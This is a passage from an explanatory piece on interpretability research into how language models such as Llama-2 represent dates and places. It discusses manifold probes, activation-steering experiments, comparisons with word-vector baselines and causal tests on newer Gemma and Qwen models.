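$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b} \; \sum_i \left( f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b \right)^2 + \text{penalties for large weights and wiggly functions}$$

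The function $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the search can't return a constant. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Together, the functions trace a curve for dates, or a sheet for places, which can bend through several dimensions of the activations.

For the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books, the most predictable function was very close to the date itself. For US places, the probe found a function easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After a rotation that makes each function as concentrated as possible, the time functions roughly separated the decades and many of the space functions picked out single states. This result is consistent with the model storing either labels or a continuous map, because the rotation favours concentrated patterns and adding up smooth waves can also produce them.

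Alexander Modell, who developed the method, also used the curve to steer the model. For each of 1,400 works, Modell added the curve's vector for a target year to the activation at the end of the title, then measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model still answered with a year about as often as without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

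The study compares the Manifold Probe with an ordinary ridge regression, and steered answers with unsteered ones. It does not run the method on word vectors or an untrained network, so it does not show how much of the curve or the sheet either would reproduce. This is a serious gap for any claim about the shape, because Karkada and colleagues found curved timelines in word vectors too.

The steering result depends less on such a comparison. Modell tried 70 target years but no random directions. The vector for one year tends to raise the probability of that year and not of the others, which general damage to the model would not do.

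It is harder to tell what the steering vectors contain. The vector for 1975 estimates how activations for works from 1975 typically differ from the average. Modell's statistical model assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else about it, but a song from 1975 is much more likely to be disco than a song from 1955. The vector may therefore encode information about disco as well as the date, and the language model could infer 1975 from either.

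### What a static baseline cannot test

Word vectors cannot reproduce any of these experiments, because a word vector has no later layers and gives no answers. The conclusions from these experiments also don't depend on a margin over word vectors. If steering along a direction changes the date that Llama-2 gives, the model uses something in that direction, even if GloVe would have predicted the date just as well.

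But a model can also use associations. Steering along a direction that means "in Japan" would change its answers about Tokyo even if that direction weren't part of any map. Steering can therefore show that the model uses the information, but not what form it takes.

To address both questions, Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match the real world more closely, separately adjusting them to match the statistics of language, and seeing which adjustment helps the model more. This works only where the two disagree, as when people often mention Sydney together with Australia although the capital is Canberra. Williams criticizes Chen and colleagues for testing only the match with real geography, and argues that a model trained only to predict text should be scored on how probable its answers are as text, not on whether they are true.

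For coordinates, Barenholtz's probes could supply both targets for each city: its true position and the position a probe predicts from its word vector. The edits to the model's activations would have to be the same length, and the most useful cities would be those whose two positions are far apart, perhaps including Kobe. If moving activations towards the true positions improved the model's predictions more than moving them towards the probe's positions, that would be evidence for a map, and it would be hard to reconcile with the deflationary argument.

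Latitude and longitude would also need separate tests. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studied the positions of objects described in a prompt, such as one object above another. Steering made the model name the intended relation in all 100 trials each for "above" and "below", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind".

### Larger and newer models

The largest transformer in the matched comparison is Llama-2-7B, released in 2023. Barenholtz notes that the strongest claims concern much larger models, which may encode more than a coarse sorting.

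The tie on dates may be due to the small size of the model tested. In the published scores for the full set of historical figures, Llama-2-70B leaves about a quarter less variance unexplained than Llama-2-7B. If the same were true of the figures that have entity vectors, R² would rise from 0.82 to about 0.86, and the tie at 0.80 would become a lead of about 0.06.

*Context Is King* (2026) reports causal tests on newer models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 31 billion parameters. Each test replaced the activation of the item a question was about with that of another item from the same context, and checked whether the answer followed the replacement. The answer did so cleanly only in models with 12 billion parameters or more. This shows that those models use the identity of the item, but the paper adds that it does not show which geometric direction carries the effect. A model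 could pass the test by retrieving separate facts about each item.

Barenholtz's scores for the static word and entity vectors do not depend on the transformer, so they could be reused in a comparison with a newer model. Anyone with the weights of an open model would only have to extract its activations for the same names and fit the same probes.
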